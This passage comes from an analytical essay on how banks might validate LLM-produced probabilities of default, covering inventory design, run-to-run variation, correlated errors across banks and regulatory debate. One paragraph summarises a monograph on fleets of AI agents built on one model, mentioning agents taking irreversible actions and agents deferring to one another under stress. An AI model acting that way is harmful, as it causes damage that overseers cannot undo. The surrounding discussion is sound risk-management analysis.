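If a bank lists the LLM only once in its model inventory, an approval for summarizing complaints can be mistaken for an approval for estimating probabilities of default (PDs). The bank also has to give every use the same materiality rating. A high rating imposes strict controls on staff who only draft emails, while a low one exempts the PDs used to price $1 billion of loans from those controls.

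Listing every combination instead would multiply the reviews. If the illustrative bank has 60 prompts and its vendor updates the LLM twice a year, validators would have to do 120 reviews a year for two changes. Separate entries can also defeat a lending cap. If five business units each registered their own prompt and each received the $125 million cap from the sample restriction, the bank could lend $625 million based on one LLM's PDs. PDs two points too low would then cost $5 million a year instead of the $1 million the bank would tolerate, even though no unit had exceeded its limit.

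Small technical choices, such as where information is placed in the input, can change a model's answers. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite, of the Spanish bank BBVA, and Merino, of the insurer VidaCaixa, asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite to name the best music album ever. They first told it in a separate message that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*. At the highest temperature, it still chose that album in 2 of 50 answers. When they put the preference in the same message as the question, or in an uploaded file, it chose the album in none of 300 answers. A bank that moved its loan files from the prompt to an upload would need to test the model's probabilities of default again, even if every word stayed the same.

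A two-level inventory would solve most of this. The bank would register each combination of LLM version, prompt, use and method of obtaining the PD as a model, and record the LLM as a shared component. It already has to do something similar when several models use the same bureau score. Validators could then test each new version once on common files, concentrate full reviews on the material uses, and set one lending cap across all of them. This fits the 2026 guidance, under which an effective inventory helps a bank understand model risk individually and in aggregate.

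Bhattacharyya and colleagues add useful controls. They rate risk by how the model is used, restrict the software to the approved task, and keep records of all or some interactions. These controls work when the bank fixes the prompt, but much less well when loan officers type their own questions, because there is no stable prompt to validate. The bank could let officers ask an LLM about a file but forbid them to use any probability it gives in conversation.

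### Different answers to the same file

An LLM can estimate a borrower's probability of default at 2.5% in the morning and 3.5% in the afternoon, even if the file hasn't changed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose treating each answer as one draw from a distribution. The analyst fixes the model, prompt and settings, runs the task many times in fresh sessions, groups answers with the same meaning, and records each group's share. The analyst then changes the wording or adds information and measures how much the shares change. The method needs only the model's answers, so a bank can apply it to a commercial LLM.

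In the credit example, the borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments. Under the classification rules in the prompt, debt payments of 40% of income meant medium risk, so that was the right answer. The researchers tried five wordings at three temperatures, with 100 runs of each. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording. Asking the LLM to review the ratio didn't help, and some such instructions lowered the share.

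Whenever the LLM was wrong, it classified the borrower as high risk. With one of the wordings, it sometimes answered "High risk", worked through the figures and then corrected itself to medium. Judged on the whole response, its answers to that wording were all correct. A bank whose software kept only the first line would have overstated the risk, so the code that reads the answer can bias results in one direction. The test used one invented borrower and a lightweight model, and the researchers don't present the results as general properties of LLMs.

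Their main measures of change have no direction. One of them, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

The table shows an invented case in which a bank attaches a PD to each risk label.

| | Low (PD 1%) | Medium (PD 3%) | High (PD 5%) | Average PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.0% |
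| After update A | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2.6% |
| After update B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.4% |

Both updates have a total variation distance of 0.1 from the original, although one lowers the average PD and the other raises it. The framework's second measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, doesn't distinguish them either. But the framework also includes an expected-loss formula, which multiplies each answer's share by a cost. If the bank used the PDs in the table as the costs, the formula would give the average PD and so show the direction of the change. The bank would still need data on defaults, or invented borrowers with known PDs, to check whether that average was right.

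Random variation does little harm to a portfolio's average. If repeated PDs for one file had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average over the 2,000 illustrative files would vary by only about 0.02 points. Choosing among the answers is more dangerous. Suppose a company's PDs average 5.5% over many runs, with the same standard deviation, and the bank approves loans with PDs up to 5%. The company would have about a 31% chance of approval on a single run. If an officer could run the file up to three times and stop at the first approval, the chance would rise to about 67%. Keeping the lowest of three PDs for every borrower would lower the average by about 0.85 points, nearly as much as the illustrative bias, even if the LLM had no bias.

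Banks have a good precedent for dealing with this in the simulations they have long used to value derivatives. They control the randomness in those simulations by fixing the number of runs and, where possible, the random seed. A bank could have its software run each loan file five times, store every answer and use the average. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend documenting the settings that control randomness, and measuring the uncertainty when exact replication is impossible.

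Repeated runs cost money, and rare answers are easy to miss. In one of the music tests, Garcia-Lorite and Merino saw seven different albums in 50 runs and eleven in 300. They also note that nobody outside the vendor can check whether runs through a commercial interface are independent. But these are ordinary sampling problems, and non-determinism is the weakest objection to validating an LLM's PDs.

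### Errors that add up

A bank that uses one LLM for several portfolios may repeat the same error in all of them. Suppose it has ten portfolios like the illustrative one, and the LLM misstates the expected loss on each by $4 million. If it understates all ten, the shortfall is $40 million. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the typical net error is only $\sqrt{10} \times \$4$ million, or about $13 million. More generally, if the errors have a correlation of $c$ and average zero across the possible outcomes, the typical net error (its standard deviation) is

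$$\$4\text{ million} \times \sqrt{10 + 90c}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives about $30 million. Adding more portfolios wouldn't solve the problem, because the typical error per portfolio would never fall below $4\sqrt{c}$ million dollars, which is about $2.8 million here.

The 2026 guidance covers the combined risk of models within a single bank. A bank could apply this to its LLM by adding up the signed errors across portfolios. If its validators instead compared each portfolio's error with a separate threshold, they might accept ten errors of $4 million each, even though they would never have accepted the combined error of $40 million.

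No one does this addition across banks. If 50 banks each had the illustrative portfolio and the same bias, they would together underestimate losses by $200 million a year, but each would see only its own $4 million. A bank that underprices loans usually notices that its rates are lower than its rivals', but it could miss the error if rivals with the same bias charged the same low rates. The opposite bias would harm borrowers more. A sound company that one bank refuses can normally apply to another, but that helps little if every bank relies on the same overstated PD.

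Banks that use the same vendor won't necessarily have the same bias, because their borrowers and prompts differ. Each bank can also recalibrate to its own defaults, which would remove much of a shared error that stays constant. But recalibration offers less protection against a model update. If a new version lowered every bank's PDs by half a percentage point on the same day, the 50 recalibrated portfolios would together understate losses by $100 million a year until the banks noticed.

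The monograph by Nagaraj and Lee is the fullest treatment of shared dependence. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in their own names. They study fleets of AI agents built on one underlying model. A fault in that model reaches every agent at once, so adding agents can't reduce the fleet's expected shortfall (its average loss in the worst cases) below a certain level. They recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model before problems occur.

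The argument about a floor applies to PDs because it rests on the same mathematics as the ten portfolios. Other parts don't apply, including the monograph's strongest claim, that monitoring can't remove the risk of irreversible harm, such as an agent taking an action nobody can undo. Loan losses are monetary, and Nagaraj and Lee themselves explain that capital works in banking because money can make up for a monetary loss. Monitoring also helps, because a bank that detects a falling average PD can stop making new loans.

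They also warn that using different models may not be enough. Agents that defer to one another under stress can make the same mistakes even if they use different models. In lending, this could happen if one bank's LLM read credit memos written by another bank's LLM. The monograph doesn't show how large any of these effects would be. Its numbers are illustrative, and the authors call calibration to real deployments the central open problem.

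Supervisors are better placed than banks to measure a shared bias, since they could ask each bank which LLM version it uses and how its average PD compares with its default rate. They have focused on other risks. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report growing concern about banks' dependence on outside technology providers. But the questions they list from US regulators are about Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control over autonomous systems, not errors in credit estimates.

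### Would the proposed adaptations catch the bias?

Of the several proposals for adapting model risk management to generative AI, the March 2025 one by Bhattacharyya and colleagues is the most detailed. Its outcome tests don't check whether probabilities are too high or too low, and it uses "bias" to mean unfair treatment of protected groups. It also proposes benchmarking against simpler methods and searching for groups of inputs on which the model performs badly. This search comes closest to a test for signed bias. It would find the manufacturers and restaurants in the earlier example if the validator measured performance by signed error.

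Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, first ask whether a financial institution needs an LLM at all. Their flowchart sends tasks that don't require interpreting complex language to simpler methods. For tasks that do, the institution weighs accuracy, interpretability, regulation and cost. This could prevent the bias, because a bank whose loan files were mostly numbers would use a scorecard instead of an LLM. They also favour hybrids in which an LLM interprets text and fixed rules make the final decision. If the final step were a regression fitted to past defaults, it would correct the average PD, but a rule that approved every loan with a PD of up to 5% would carry the bias into lending decisions.

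Meghji, writing on Substack, advises banks to extend SR 11-7 instead of inventing a new programme. A bank would apply its existing validation and monitoring to high-risk AI uses, then document where the process fits poorly, such as with variable outputs, continuous vendor updates and underlying models it didn't train, and how it compensates. Of the proposals, this is probably the most likely to catch a signed bias, because a bank that already back-tests its scorecards would run the same test on the LLM.

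| Proposal | Closest step to a test for signed bias | Would it catch the illustrative bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Performance metrics and a search for weak groups | Only if the bank adds signed error to the metrics |
| *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* | Comparison with a known right answer | On invented borrowers, if the bank measures direction; not on real loans without outcomes |
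| Tavasoli and colleagues | A check on whether a simpler method would do | No, but it might lead the bank to use a scorecard instead |
| Meghji | The bank's existing outcomes analysis | Yes, if those tests compare average PDs with default rates |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Limits on shared dependence | No, but they would reduce the total loss |

The missing test has been around for a long time and takes little work to run. Any of these proposals could include it by requiring the bank to report the signed bias for each material use. Banks would still have difficulty separating bias from the effects of a bad economy.

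### Do banks need new rules?

Some commentators think existing tools are enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. He is a professor at the Wharton School and was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*), so he has experience of supervision but may also be inclined to trust it. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, called the federal framework well positioned to accommodate AI, though it asked for clear and consistent expectations. Its members have an interest in avoiding new rules, and it wrote in October 2025, when SR 11-7 was still in force.

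For a signed bias, this position is right about methods. A binomial test works on an LLM's PDs just as it does on a scorecard's, and a challenger scorecard needs no new theory. But the April 2026 exclusion removed the expectation that a bank would use these methods. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, has said banks should decide their own best uses for new technologies. That approach works well for banks that test their models thoroughly, but it gives other banks no particular reason to start.

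Critics of the exclusion focus on this gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted LLMs poorly and that applying it rigidly was slowing their adoption. It objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it, and predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) says the resulting rulebook no longer covers what banks do.

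In *Regulators need to provide banks with clarity around AI adoption*, Tang and Robinson also call for clear rules as soon as possible. They work for Codat, a technology vendor that may gain if uncertainty stops holding banks back. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

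General law and accounting standards still apply, and OCC examiners now have their own framework, so the critics somewhat overstate the gap. But none of these specifically requires a bank to compare an LLM's average PD with the observed default rate. An examiner who asked for the comparison and didn't get it would have to argue from general principles.

The best defence of the exclusion is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Stanley argues that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for tools whose behaviour changes after deployment and whose users keep finding new applications. He adds that going without a model can be risky too, such as when a bank can't use AI to find weaknesses in its software but attackers already do.

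Both points are weaker for PDs than for cyber defence. A bank can fix the LLM's version and prompt for pricing loans, at least until the version is retired, and validate that combination. It also already has a way to price loans, so a delay does it little harm. A rule about prompts or temperature settings might well be obsolete within a year, but a requirement to compare predicted with observed defaults would still be relevant because it applies to any method that produces a PD. Canada's supervisor has taken roughly this approach, with principles that don't vary by type of algorithm. The speed of change is therefore a good reason to avoid rules about how an LLM works, but not to exempt its PDs from outcomes analysis.
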